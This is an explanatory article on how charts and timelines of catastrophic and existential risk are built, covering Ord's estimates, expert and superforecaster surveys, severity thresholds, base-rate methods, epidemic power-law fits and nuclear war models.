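# Charts and timelines of catastrophic and existential risk, and the uncertainty behind them

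## What risk charts show

Charts of catastrophic and existential risk compare threats to humanity, such as pandemics, nuclear war, climate change, asteroid impacts and advanced artificial intelligence. Most give a probability for each threat, and some also show how much damage it would do or how its probability grows over the years. Philosophers, forecasting groups and international bodies make these charts, mostly to help people judge which dangers deserve attention first. Few of the events have ever happened, so the numbers are based on a mix of models, personal judgement and sparse records that varies from threat to threat.

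A much-quoted example is Table 6.1 in *The Precipice* (March 2020), by Toby Ord, a moral philosopher then at Oxford University. The table gives Ord's own estimates of the chance that each of eleven threats will cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. Aird (2020), who collected such estimates in a public database, lists every row. In the table, "anthropogenic" means caused by people, and "unaligned" AI means, roughly, AI whose goals conflict with human values.

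| Threat | Ord's odds over 100 years | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.0000001% |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| *Total natural risk* | *1 in 10,000* | *0.01%* |
| "Naturally" arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
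| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Other anthropogenic risks | 1 in 50 | 2% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3% |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | 1 in 30 | 3% |
| Unaligned artificial intelligence | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| *Total anthropogenic risk* | *1 in 6* | *17%* |
| *Total existential risk* | *1 in 6* | *17%* |

The eleven threats add up to about 19%, slightly more than the stated total, because the chances of events that could overlap can't simply be added. AI, engineered pandemics, and the "unforeseen" and "other" anthropogenic risks make up 98% of that sum. According to Aird's *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (2020), the "other" row covers dystopias, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments. More than a quarter of the risk in the table therefore comes from two catch-all categories,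 and the "unforeseen" one names no specific threat.

In a risk chart, the outcome matters as much as the odds. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Its forms include extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which people never recover, and a dystopia from which they never escape. Extinction means the death of all humans or, in some studies, of all but a very small number. The bar for a global catastrophe is much lower. It is an event that does severe harm worldwide, with a death threshold that differs from study to study. Covid-19 may have killed more than 25 million people, but Ord does not count it as an existential risk.

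### How Ord arrived at the numbers

Ord explained the table in a podcast interview, Wiblin, Koehler and Harris's *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (2020). The book's discussion of each threat gives figures that scientists would stand behind, while the table gives Ord's subjective estimates. Ord thought it almost irresponsible to write a book on these risks and call them "serious" without telling readers whether that meant a chance of one in a million or far higher.

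Even the asteroid row involves judgement, because Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000,000 has to cover asteroids, comets and humanity's chance of surviving an impact. Astronomers put the chance that an asteroid 10 kilometres across hits the Earth at about 1 in 1.5 million in an average century. They have plotted the paths of the known ones, which lowers the figure for the next hundred years to at most a hundredth of that. Comets of the same size strike about as often and are harder to track. Nobody knows how likely humanity would be to survive such an impact, with or without stockpiled food.

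Ord bases his estimate for natural threats as a group on humanity's record of survival. *Homo sapiens* has lasted about 2,000 centuries. Had the risk been 1% per century, the chance of lasting that long would be 0.99 multiplied by itself 2,000 times, or about 2 in a billion. Ord concludes that the natural risk must be below roughly 1 in 2,000 per century. Technologies that are only decades old, or do not exist yet, have no such record, so Ord multiplies guesses instead. The nuclear row is a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war times a 2% chance that such a war would end humanity's potential, which gives 0.1%. The AI row is a 50% chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity this century, times a 20% chance that they then lose control of the future. Ord took the 50% from the typical views of AI experts and the public. He based the 20% on weaker evidence, the difficulty that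 alignment researchers report in their own work.

Ord dates a catastrophe to the point of no return, not to the time of the deaths, so an asteroid catastrophe would "happen" at the last moment when people could still have deflected the asteroid or stored enough food. Ord's estimates, including the total of 1 in 6, also allow for the efforts Ord expects humanity to make. If people carried on mostly ignoring these risks, Ord told Wiblin and colleagues, the total would be about 1 in 3.

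### Orders of magnitude

Ord writes in his caption that the estimates should be read as showing the right order of magnitude, and that each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 differ by one order of magnitude, and the asteroid and AI estimates differ by five. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances multiply the value by the same factor, so the step from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 is as long as the step from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10.

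The factor of 3 probably comes from this scale. A reader who replied to Aird's post pointed out that the midpoint between two powers of ten on a logarithmic scale is a factor of about 3.16 from each. Rounding to the nearest power of ten can therefore change an estimate by a factor of about 3. If this explanation is right, the caption means that the estimates have the correct number of zeros. Aird found this surprisingly confident for such a topic and suspected that even the number of zeros is uncertain for many rows, though less so for asteroids, where there are data and established models.

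Taken at face value, the caption leaves part of the ranking uncertain. The risk from AI could be anywhere from 1 in 30 to 3 in 10, and the risk from engineered pandemics from 1 in 90 to 1 in 10. These ranges overlap, so either risk could be the larger. But an error of that size would not bring the risk from asteroids close to the risk from AI.

Rounding also hides change. Four years after the book, Ord, in *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), went back over four of the threats:

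- **Climate change: down.** Emissions are no longer heading along the worst of the standard pathways. Climate scientists have also narrowed the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, and much of the existential risk lay in the extremes.
- **Nuclear war: up.** Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last treaty limiting US and Russian arsenals was nearing its end, and funding for work on arms reduction had collapsed.
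- **Pandemics: mixed.** Scientists developed Covid vaccines within a year, but governments spent little on preparing for the next pandemic, and risky research on pathogens carried on.
- **AI: mixed.** Governments had begun to take the risk seriously while the largest technology companies raced each other. The shift to language models cut both ways.

Ord gave no new odds because he had rounded the old ones, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and "none of them have moved that far". Nuclear risk, for example, could double without changing the table, because the figure of 1 in 1,000 would have to rise above about 1 in 300 before it rounded to 1 in 100.

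### What the probabilities mean

People use the word "probability" in two ways, and Ord's table involves both. A frequency is how often something happens over many similar cases, such as how often a die lands on three, or how often it rains on days when the forecast gave a 1 in 6 chance of rain. A degree of belief is how strongly a person expects something, given what they know, and it can apply to an event that will happen once or never. *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction*, a 2023 article by a data scientist in The Conversation, gives an example of an estimate based on frequency. In 2022, Jean-Marc Salotti used past impacts on the Moon to estimate the odds of an extinction-level asteroid strike in the next century at about 1 in 300 million. That is 300 times lower than Ord's figure, though Ord's figure also covers comets.

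The same article describes two tests of a set of probabilities. They are well calibrated if events given a 1 in 6 chance happen about one time in six, and they discriminate well if likelier events have higher numbers. Nobody can check the calibration of estimates of human extinction, and the article concludes that Ord's figures are best read as a ranking. But the figures are more than a ranking, because Ord multiplied 5% by 2%, and ranks can't be multiplied. Their sizes are meaningful as statements of belief, even if no run of outcomes will ever confirm them.

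When many people give estimates, a chart usually shows their median, which is the middle answer when the answers are put in order. The median is the 50th percentile, because half the answers are at or below it. Likewise, 90% are at or below the 90th percentile. The median can be far from the mean, or average, because a minority of high answers raises the mean but barely changes the median. Aird records that in July 2019, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a median of 1% and a mean of 8% for human extinction by 2100.

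### Five kinds of figure

**Ranked tables and bar charts** list threats alongside the probability of a single outcome by a single date. If Ord's AI bar were 10 centimetres long on an ordinary axis, the bar for nuclear war would be 1 millimetre long and the one for asteroids a thousandth of a millimetre, so such charts often use a logarithmic scale. In an earlier ranking, participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk gave median chances of extinction by 2100 of 5% from nanotechnology weapons, 5% from superintelligent AI, 2% from an engineered pandemic and 1% from nuclear war. Ord has no separate row for nanotechnology, and his probability for nuclear war is ten times lower even though it covers a broader outcome than extinction.

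A **likelihood–severity grid** shows each threat as a point or cell, with its probability on one axis and the damage it would do on the other. The World Economic Forum's annual risk reports rank threats by both likelihood and impact. According to *Ranking of Potential Causes of Human Extinction* by Risk Frontiers, a firm that models natural disasters, extreme weather ranked first for likelihood in the years up to 2020, while weapons of mass destruction ranked first for impact until "climate action failure" displaced them in 2020. Risk Frontiers suspects that shifting perceptions explain a good part of such changes in ranking.

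An **exceedance curve** shows the size of a disaster on the horizontal axis and how often people should expect one at least that large on the vertical axis, so it can only fall from left to right. Asteroids follow this pattern. Ord cites figures of about 920 near-Earth asteroids between 1 and 10 kilometres across and about four larger ones, so roughly 924 are at least 1 kilometre across and four are at least 10. Asteroids in the largest group hit Earth about once in 150 million years. These figures measure size by the asteroid's width, so a curve of deaths would also need an estimate of how many people each impact would kill.

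**Cumulative probability curves** plot time on the horizontal axis and the chance that an event has happened by each date on the vertical axis. Each curve depends on a hazard rate, which is the chance that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. Open Nuclear Network's *Atomic Horizons* notes that the cumulative risk of nuclear weapons use keeps rising even if the yearly risk stays low. A steady 1% a year, for example, grows to about 63% over a century. In March 2022 Max Roser, founder of Our World in Data, drew curves of this kind for nuclear war. The economics blog Marginal Revolution shared them in *Cumulative probabilities for nuclear war* (2022) and warned readers not to take them as highly exact, particularly about whether one year's risk is independent of the next.

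**Symbolic dials.** The Doomsday Clock represents danger as time left until midnight, with no scale of probability. Midnight stands for global catastrophe from human-made technologies. A board of experts resets the hand, most recently to 85 seconds in January 2026 (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *It is now 85 seconds to midnight*, 2026). The setting was 2 minutes in 2018 and 100 seconds in 2020. The Bulletin calls the Clock a metaphor and, in an FAQ reprinted by Middle East Transparent, "not a forecasting tool". The Bulletin's editor, John Mecklin, told Scientific American that he understood why people take it for a metric (*It's Doomsday Clock Time Again*). A move from 100 seconds to 85 signals to the public that the board is more worried, not that any probability has risen by 15%.

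### From question to picture

Leaving symbolic dials aside, making one of these figures can take up to five steps, in this order:

1. Choose the outcome, the deadline and the categories of threat.
2. Estimate a probability for each threat from past events, from models or from expert judgement. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 (XPT), for instance, collected forecasts from specialists and from generalists with strong forecasting records.
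3. Pool the estimates into one number, where several people have given them.
4. Spread that number over time, if the figure is to show dates.
5. Draw the result, which means choosing axes, a scale and some way to mark uncertainty.

Ord worked alone, so he had no other estimates to pool, and a table with one figure per century doesn't need a curve. A timeline built from many people's forecasts goes through all five steps.

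## Choosing the outcome, the deadline and the categories

The makers of a risk chart settle part of its ranking before they estimate any probability, when they choose its outcome, deadline and categories. The 2008 conference survey, which covered more than extinction, shows how much the choice of severity matters. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, asked participants how likely each of eight threats was to kill at least 1 million people, at least 1 billion, or everyone, before 2100. These were the median answers:

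| Threat | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| All acts of nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
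| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |

Of the eight risks, natural pandemics rank second at a million deaths and seventh at extinction, while AI rises from seventh to joint first. The participants evidently thought that a natural pandemic would almost always leave survivors, but that an AI disaster that killed a million people had roughly an even chance of killing everyone. The same beliefs would therefore produce very different charts for the two outcomes.

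The survey was informal, and Sandberg and Bostrom left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero. The rows also count deaths differently. Participants considered deaths in the single biggest pandemic but total deaths across all nuclear wars, which makes each threshold easier to pass for nuclear war.

### Thresholds in use

Samotsvety, a group of forecasters who published a table of sixteen possible calamities in October 2024, used a low threshold. The Future of Humanity Institute, a former research centre at Oxford, counted 10 million deaths as a global catastrophe and 10,000 as too few, but set no exact threshold between them. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) also used 10 million deaths in its survey of 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters, generalists with records of unusually accurate forecasts. The Forecasting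 Research Institute, which ran the XPT, set two much higher thresholds.

| Threshold | Who uses it | Period |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1 million direct deaths in one year | Samotsvety | Next 10 years |
| 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage | Future of Humanity Institute | None |
| More than 10 million deaths from nuclear weapons within five years | Williams and colleagues | By 2045 |
| More than 10% of humanity dead within five years | Forecasting Research Institute (XPT) | By 2030, 2050 and 2100 |
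| Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 people left | Forecasting Research Institute (XPT) | By 2030, 2050 and 2100 |
| Permanent loss of humanity's potential | Ord | 100 years |

Ten per cent of humanity is about 800 million people, which is 80 times the threshold in the nuclear study and 800 times Samotsvety's. Some definitions have no numerical threshold. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a report from the US research organisation RAND, covers incidents that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization" worldwide. Two people could agree on all of a pandemic's effects and still disagree about whether it meets that description.

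A threshold with a time limit also excludes slow disasters. The Black Death and the Mongol conquests each killed about 20% of humanity, but Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out that they took decades, too long for the XPT's five-year limit. Samotsvety's one-year limit excludes even more. One of its forecasters cited an estimate that the collapse of the Soviet Union led to 3 million extra deaths in Russia over ten years, or about 300,000 a year. Another cited a World Health Organization projection of 250,000 extra deaths a year from climate change by 2050. At either rate, a million people would die in three to four years without the threshold being passed.

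### Volcanoes: two estimates a thousand times apart

Samotsvety estimates a 1% chance that a volcano will kill more than a million people in a single year during the next decade. Ord estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of an existential catastrophe from a supervolcano, or about 0.001% per decade. The first estimate is a thousand times the second, but both can be right because they are for different outcomes.

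First, the two estimates cover different eruptions. Volcanologists grade eruptions on the Volcanic Explosivity Index, where each upper grade means about ten times as much erupted material as the one below. Ord's row covers supervolcanoes, at grade 8, while Samotsvety looked at grades 6 and 7. By Samotsvety's figures, a grade 6 eruption happens every 50 to 100 years and a grade 7 every 500 to 1,000.

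Samotsvety then estimated how often such eruptions would kill a million people. To do so, a grade 6 eruption would have to happen near a very large city that people could not evacuate in time, and the chance of that is at most 0.04% per decade. A grade 7 eruption could also kill through disruption over a much wider area, although counting those deaths stretches the word "direct" in Samotsvety's threshold. The chance of a million deaths from a grade 7 eruption is between 0.08% and 0.46% per decade. A rough count of past eruptions that would kill a million people today suggested a range of 0% to 2%. The forecasters settled on 0.2% to 2%, which they called a judgement call.

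Ord's outcome is far harder to reach. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of the research, reports that volcanologists doubt that any single eruption could cause human extinction. Eruptions as large as that of Toba, 74,000 years ago, happen somewhere between once in 60,000 years and once in 6 million years. At the higher frequency, the chance of one in a given century is 1 in 600, so Ord's estimate would imply that about one in seventeen such eruptions ends humanity's potential. At the lower frequency, the chance is 1 in 60,000, and Ord's estimate could be right only if smaller eruptions were existential threats too.

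An outcome cannot be more likely than a broader outcome that includes it. An eruption that ended humanity's potential would almost certainly kill at least a million people in a single year, so the two estimates would contradict each other only if Ord's were higher.

### Nuclear war: 10 million deaths or 10% of humanity

For nuclear war, the same check turns up a problem. These are the median forecasts from the two studies, with the closest deadlines available:

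| Outcome | Deadline | Superforecasters | Nuclear experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10 million dead (Williams and colleagues, 2024) | 2045 | 1% | 5% |
| More than 10% of humanity dead (XPT, 2022) | 2050 | 1.83% | 3.4% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people left (XPT, 2022) | 2050 | 0.01% | 0.12% |

The experts' probability falls as the outcome gets worse, as it should, but only from 5% to 3.4% for a death toll 80 times higher. The superforecasters' probability rises from 1% to 1.83%. Both of their figures can be right only if nearly half of the 1.83% risk falls in years that the later study did not cover, 2022 to early 2024 or 2045 to 2050.

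A more likely explanation is that different people answered. The XPT had 88 superforecasters on this question and the later study had 41, and opinions within each group varied widely. The middle half of the superforecasters in the later study gave answers from 0.15% to 2.3%, a range that includes the XPT's median. The gap between the two medians is therefore weak evidence about the effect of severity, but a chart with one bar from each study would show the worse catastrophe as the more likely one.

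Asking one group about several thresholds mostly avoids this. The XPT superforecasters gave a 4% chance that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people in a single event by 2030, though fewer than half of them answered that question. They gave 0.5% for the death of 10% of humanity and 0.001% for extinction by the same date. These last two forecasts are far apart, and the equivalent forecasts for 2050 still differ by a factor of about 180, so it matters which one a chart shows.

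The threshold also determines which scientific disputes affect the answer. The XPT's nuclear experts gave an 8% probability that nuclear weapons would kill 10% of humanity by 2100, twice the superforecasters' 4%. Their probability of extinction by the same date was 0.55%, more than seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the groups disagreed less about the chance of nuclear conflict than about nuclear winter, the global cooling and crop failure that smoke from burning cities might cause. Nuclear winter matters much more to a forecast of extinction than to a forecast of 1,000 deaths.

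### The deadline can reverse a ranking

In the XPT, superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 at 0.0001%, a tenth of their figure for nuclear weapons. For 2100, they put it at 0.38%, about five times the nuclear figure. A chart of these same forecasts would therefore rank nuclear weapons first if it used the 2030 deadline and AI first if it used 2100. Nuclear arsenals already existed in 2022, but the AI systems that people feared most did not, so a short deadline left out more of the risk from AI.

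### Rows that overlap

Seven people contributed to Samotsvety's table, though not all of them to every row. Some rows combine the personal estimates of three to six forecasters, while others, such as volcanoes and asteroids, come from what the group thought was the best available model. An event counts in every row it fits. In Samotsvety's example, an AI invents a biological weapon and an army uses it in a third world war, which would count under "AI", "biological weapons" and "WW3". It would presumably also count under "war", since that row includes "WW3".

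This rule suits someone who wants to know how many disasters involve AI, because the AI row covers all of them. But the rows sum to about 98%, and that sum isn't the chance of at least one disaster. Without "WW3", and if the other rows were independent of each other, that chance would be about 61%. Disasters that belong in several rows would lower it. The forecasters may also have applied the rule differently, as one of them was unsure whether wars that AI caused belonged in the AI row.

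Another approach is to ask people to divide 100% among the categories. Williams and colleagues asked which conflict would be the primary cause of a nuclear catastrophe, if one happened, and participants split their probability between five pairs of adversaries and "other". Those figures add up to 100%, but the method requires each catastrophe to have one main cause.

Subtotals depend on similar decisions. Ord lists "naturally" arising pandemics among the anthropogenic risks, and ÓhÉigeartaigh groups them with threats linked to human activity, because contact between people contributes so much to the spread of disease. If Ord had counted them as natural, his total for natural risk would have doubled from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000, while his anthropogenic total would still have rounded to 17%.

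### The row for "the unexpected"

The third-highest row in Samotsvety's table is "the unexpected", at 21%. Four forecasters gave estimates for it, ranging from 15% to 30%. One found it funny that the row came out so high after the group had tried hard to list everything that could go wrong. It worried another, because the usual rules for updating probabilities don't work when the right category is missing from the list.

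The size of a catch-all row like "the unexpected" depends on which risks the rest of the list names. If Samotsvety had forgotten natural pandemics, they would have belonged in that row. The group also named some threats that it might have forecast if it had had more energy, including nuclear war, ecosystem collapse and widespread civil disorder. It isn't clear from its note on the row whether these count as unexpected. Nuclear war, which has its own row in most other charts, is therefore included in this one only as part of "war" and "WW3", and perhaps "the unexpected".

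The Global Challenges Foundation includes "unknown consequences" among its twelve risks, much like the "unforeseen" row in Ord's table. A chart without such a row leaves out threats that its makers failed to think of. Adding more named rows can also distort the estimates, because people tend to give a higher total when a category is split into named parts. Sandberg and Bostrom thought this effect, called unpacking bias, had probably influenced their survey.

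### Causes that work through one another

Disasters often have several causes, but separate rows in a chart suggest that each cause acts alone. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 published estimates covering 13 kinds of hazard. They note that a global catastrophe tends to combine an event that sets it off, a collapse that spreads the damage worldwide and a failure to take adequate precautions. Charts usually name only the first of these in their rows.

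ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks nuclear war is unlikely to wipe out humanity directly, but expects it would badly weaken people's ability to deal with other threats. If a pandemic then killed the survivors, the extinction could go in the nuclear row, the pandemic row or both.

Great-power war has no row in Ord's table, so a reader looking only for the largest risks would miss it. Yet according to Wiblin and colleagues, Ord estimates that it adds more than a percentage point of existential risk over the next century, which is over a hundred times the total for natural risks. Since Ord's row for nuclear war is only 0.1%, most of the effect must come through other rows, such as engineered pandemics and AI.

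### Assumptions about what people will do

A probability also depends on how hard people try to prevent the disaster. Beard and colleagues generally assume "business as usual", meaning that efforts to reduce each risk stay about the same as when it was estimated. They suspect that this overstates future risk because it leaves out new technology and better governance, though economic growth could also make global systems more fragile. Ord's table allows for greater efforts, which roughly halves its total. A chart that mixed the two kinds of estimate could show one threat as about twice as likely as another that was equally dangerous.

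One remedy is to give a separate figure for each course of action, as climate scientists do when they model several paths for future emissions. Williams and colleagues did something similar for nuclear war. They asked experts and superforecasters how much six policies, including a crisis communications network between all nuclear-armed states, would change the risk. The median expert thought all six together would halve it, and the median superforecaster thought they would cut it by 42%. But the median expert gave the communications network only a 15% chance of going ahead.

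When an estimate falls, the chart alone can't show whether people made the world safer or learned that the risk was already lower than they had thought. Ord lowered his estimate of climate risk for both reasons. People brought down expected emissions, and a narrower range for warming showed that the risk had been lower all along.

Publishing an estimate can change the risk too. Beard and colleagues point out that people who take a threat more seriously may work harder to prevent it. If the disaster never comes, nobody can easily tell whether the estimate was too high or the warning worked. Warnings can also backfire. According to Wiblin and colleagues, a treaty against biological weapons inspired Japan's programme to build them in the Second World War, because weapons worth banning were thought to be especially good to have.

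Forecasters disagree about whether a warning event would raise or lower the risk of catastrophe. Williams and colleagues asked how an accidental nuclear detonation before 2030 would change the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045. About half the experts and 60% of the superforecasters would raise their estimates, but roughly 15% of participants would lower theirs, because they thought the accident could prompt action to reduce the risk.

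## Estimates from past events and models

After choosing the outcome, deadline and categories, forecasters estimate a probability for each threat. Most start by counting past events, if there are any, and turn to models when there are very few or none.

### Counting past events

A base rate is how often events of a kind have happened in the past. For its row on natural pandemics, Samotsvety counted four in the last 100 years: the influenzas of 1957 and 1968, HIV/AIDS and Covid-19. That is 4% a year, and the chance of at least one in ten years is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about 33.5%. The forecasters then adjusted the figure to account for the fact that medicine has improved, but people travel more and may resist lockdowns after Covid. Their answers ran from 10% to 30%, and they settled on 22%.

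Simple division fails for rarer events, because an event that has never happened would get a probability of zero. A common remedy is Laplace's rule of succession, named after the French mathematician. If an event has happened in s of the last n years, the rule gives its probability next year as

(s + 1) / (n + 2).

The formula assumes that every yearly probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible before looking at the record. After updating on s events in n years, the average of the possible probabilities, weighted by their plausibility, is exactly this fraction. This is the same as adding two imaginary years to the record, one with the event and one without. For pandemics, it raises the estimate only from 4% to 5/102, or 4.9%. For something that has not happened in 100 years, the estimate is 1/102, or about 1%, and the 1 in the numerator comes from the imaginary year with the event.

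### Four estimates for one solar storm

Solar storms are bursts of charged particles and magnetic field from the Sun that can damage power grids and satellites. The benchmark is the Carrington event of 1859. In 2024, Samotsvety set out several ways to estimate the chance of another storm at least as large.

| Method | Reasoning | Chance per decade |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation from smaller storms | A curve fitted to modern measurements | 0.7% |
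| Time since the last one | An even chance of another within 165 years | 4.1% |
| Longer historical record | About one storm every 151 years | 6.4% |
| Laplace's rule | 2/167 a year | 11.3% |

The lowest figure, 0.7% per decade, comes from David Roodman, a researcher for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Roodman fitted a curve to recent storms and used it to estimate how often a storm as large as the 1859 Carrington event would occur. At that rate, the chance of at least one such storm in 165 years would be only 10.9%, so if the estimate is right, the Carrington event was unlikely.

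The 4.1% is based only on the time since 1859. It assumes that after 165 years without another such storm, there is an even chance of waiting at least 165 more. The yearly probability p must then satisfy (1 − p)¹⁶⁵ = 0.5, so p is 0.42%. The 6.4% depends on reconstructions of storms from before modern measurements.

For one storm in 165 years, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 2/167, or 1.2% a year. But the 165 years begin with the storm itself, so it is counted only because someone chose to start there. Leaving it out gives 1/167 a year, or 5.8% per decade. Samotsvety left out the starting event when it applied the rule to volcanoes, using 1/209 a year for an eruption like Tambora's in 1815. Counting that eruption, as the solar formula counts the storm, would have nearly doubled the estimate.

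The highest of the four estimates is 16 times the lowest, but they are compatible because Roodman's 95% range, from almost zero to 11.9% per decade, contains the other three. A bar drawn at 0.7% would not show this range. The geophysicist J. J. Love, quoted by Beard and colleagues, compared two other estimates and could conclude only that the probability is "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly likely".

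Even so, the probability of a storm is better known than its consequences. The forecasters put the chance that a Carrington-sized storm would kill a million people in a year at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10. Combining this with a storm probability of 4.1% to 11.3%, they estimated a 0.00066% to 0.71% chance per decade of a storm that deadly. Multiplying the two lowest figures and the two highest would give a wider range, 0.00041% to 1.13%, but both inputs are unlikely to be at their extremes together.

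Samotsvety's table lists 0.2% for this row. That figure and the range both fit a log-normal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If the group calculated them this way, 0.2% is the mean and the median is about 0.02%. Choosing the median over the mean would then change the bar's value by a factor of ten, nearly as much as the choice among the four methods does for the storm.

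### Extrapolating from smaller epidemics

Roodman's approach needs a long list of smaller events. Epidemics are one source. In a list of 72 epidemics since 429 BC, the median death toll is 76,000 but the mean is 4.9 million, because a few disasters such as the Black Death account for most of the deaths.

Distributions like this have a heavy tail, meaning that probability falls slowly as size grows. The usual model is a power law, in which the chance of an event of size x or larger is proportional to 1/x^α for large x. A smaller α means a heavier tail. If α is 0.71, an epidemic ten times as severe is only about five times as rare (10^0.71 ≈ 5). With logarithmic scales on both axes, the exceedance curve becomes a straight line, which is easy to extend beyond the data.

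The value of 0.71 comes from *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* by Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021). They collected 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, of which 182 had known death tolls, and measured each by its intensity, the share of the world's population that it killed per year. They stopped at 1945 because vaccines and effective treatments had ended many later epidemics. The shape of the intensity distribution seemed to stay the same over the centuries, but the number of epidemics per year varied ninefold, so they fitted one curve for intensity and let the yearly number change.

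The 1918–1920 influenza pandemic killed 5.7 people per thousand per year, equivalent to about 46 million deaths a year in today's population. Marani and colleagues estimate that an epidemic at least that intense should occur about once in 400 years at today's rate, with a 95% interval of 332 to 489 years.

That interval is surprisingly narrow for such a rare event. The team calculated it by altering every recorded intensity at random by up to 50%, refitting the curve, and repeating this 10,000 times. It therefore reflects errors in the historical records but not uncertainty about the model. In the same paper, a standard model with a constant rate gives 235 years, and a tripling in the rate at which new diseases emerge, which the team considers plausible in the coming decades, gives 127. Both are well outside the interval. The 400-year figure also combines the number of epidemics in 2000–2019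 with a curve fitted to data from before 1945, so it leaves out any effect of modern medicine on how deadly epidemics become.

In a conference abstract from the same year, Marani and colleagues extended the curve much further. Assuming that a vaccine or treatment takes a year to arrive, they estimated that a pandemic would kill most of humanity more often than once every 12,000 years, a chance of at least 0.8% per century. Such a pandemic would be nearly 90 times as intense as the worst in their record.

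Cirillo and Taleb published the list of 72 epidemics in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020). They fitted a curve to the 25 epidemics that killed more than about 200,000 people and found an even heavier tail, with α at about 0.62. They report the inverse of α, 1.62, with a standard error of 0.52. The 95% interval implies that an epidemic ten times as deadly could be anywhere from 2 to 46 times as rare.

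When α is below 1, a pure power law has an infinite mean, because ever larger epidemics add more to the average than their rarity takes away. Real epidemics can't kill more people than are alive. Cirillo and Taleb dealt with this limit by converting each death toll y into

z = L − H × ln[(H − y) / (H − L)],

where L is the smallest toll they count and H is the world population, 7.7 billion. The conversion hardly touches the historical figures, so the Black Death's 137.5 million becomes about 138.7 million. But as y approaches the whole population, z grows without limit. They could therefore fit an unbounded curve to the converted figures and then convert the results back. This put the mean toll of an epidemic above the cut-off at 20.1 million, compared with 13.9 million in the record. *Moments of undersampled distributions* (2024) makes a similar point about the limit, that a power law can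 describe a finite set of epidemics well but gives absurd averages.

Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, disputed that the data show a power law. A log-normal curve, which has a finite mean, fitted all 72 epidemics well, and data simulated from it passed the same graphical checks that Cirillo and Taleb had used. The power law fitted as well as the log-normal only for the 21 largest epidemics, those above about 350,000 deaths. Its exponent also changed whenever Corral moved the cut-off, which shouldn't happen with a true power law.

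The dispute matters less for some death tolls than the choice of cut-off does. The published curves imply these chances that an epidemic of the kind in the list would kill 800 million people, or about a tenth of humanity:

| Curve fitted to the same list | Chance per epidemic |
|---|---|
| Corral's log-normal, all 72 epidemics | 0.3% |
| Cirillo and Taleb's power law, above 200,000 deaths | 0.4% |
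| Corral's power law, above 33,000 deaths | 1.9% |

None of these is a probability per year. Calculating one would require knowing how often epidemics start, and the list is a poor guide to that. It has ten epidemics from the 17 centuries before 1300 and twelve that began in 2008 or later, most of them small outbreaks that earlier chroniclers were unlikely to have recorded. It also uses the April 2020 toll of 133,500 deaths for Covid-19, so one of the worst pandemics in history fell below the cut-off for the tail.

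Disaster modellers have since tried to rely less on such lists. *Global health 2050*, a 2024 report, describes work by Madhav and colleagues, who estimated how often pandemics start and how far they spread, and simulated tens of thousands of possible respiratory pandemics. Such simulations can include travel and treatments that didn't exist in 1918, but their results depend on how well the modellers understand each step.

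### Multiplying along a chain

The United States and Russia have never fought a nuclear war, so analysts have no past cases to fit a curve to. Instead, they break the path to war into steps and multiply the chance of each, given that the earlier ones have happened. Martin Hellman of Stanford University multiplied the chances of four events in a path to war that starts with a crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962. He puts the risk of full-scale nuclear war at around 1% a year, with a rough range of 0.3% to 3%.

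Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, built a more detailed model of one route to war, in which a country mistakes a false alarm for an attack and fires back. In the American system, such a mistake would normally pass through four stages:

1. A satellite or radar reports a possible attack, and officers investigate. This happened between 43 and 255 times a year from 1977 to 1983.
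2. A different type of sensor seems to confirm the report. This happened either twice a year or not at all.
3. Officers have high confidence in the warning and brief the president.
4. The president orders a launch before the supposed missiles can land.

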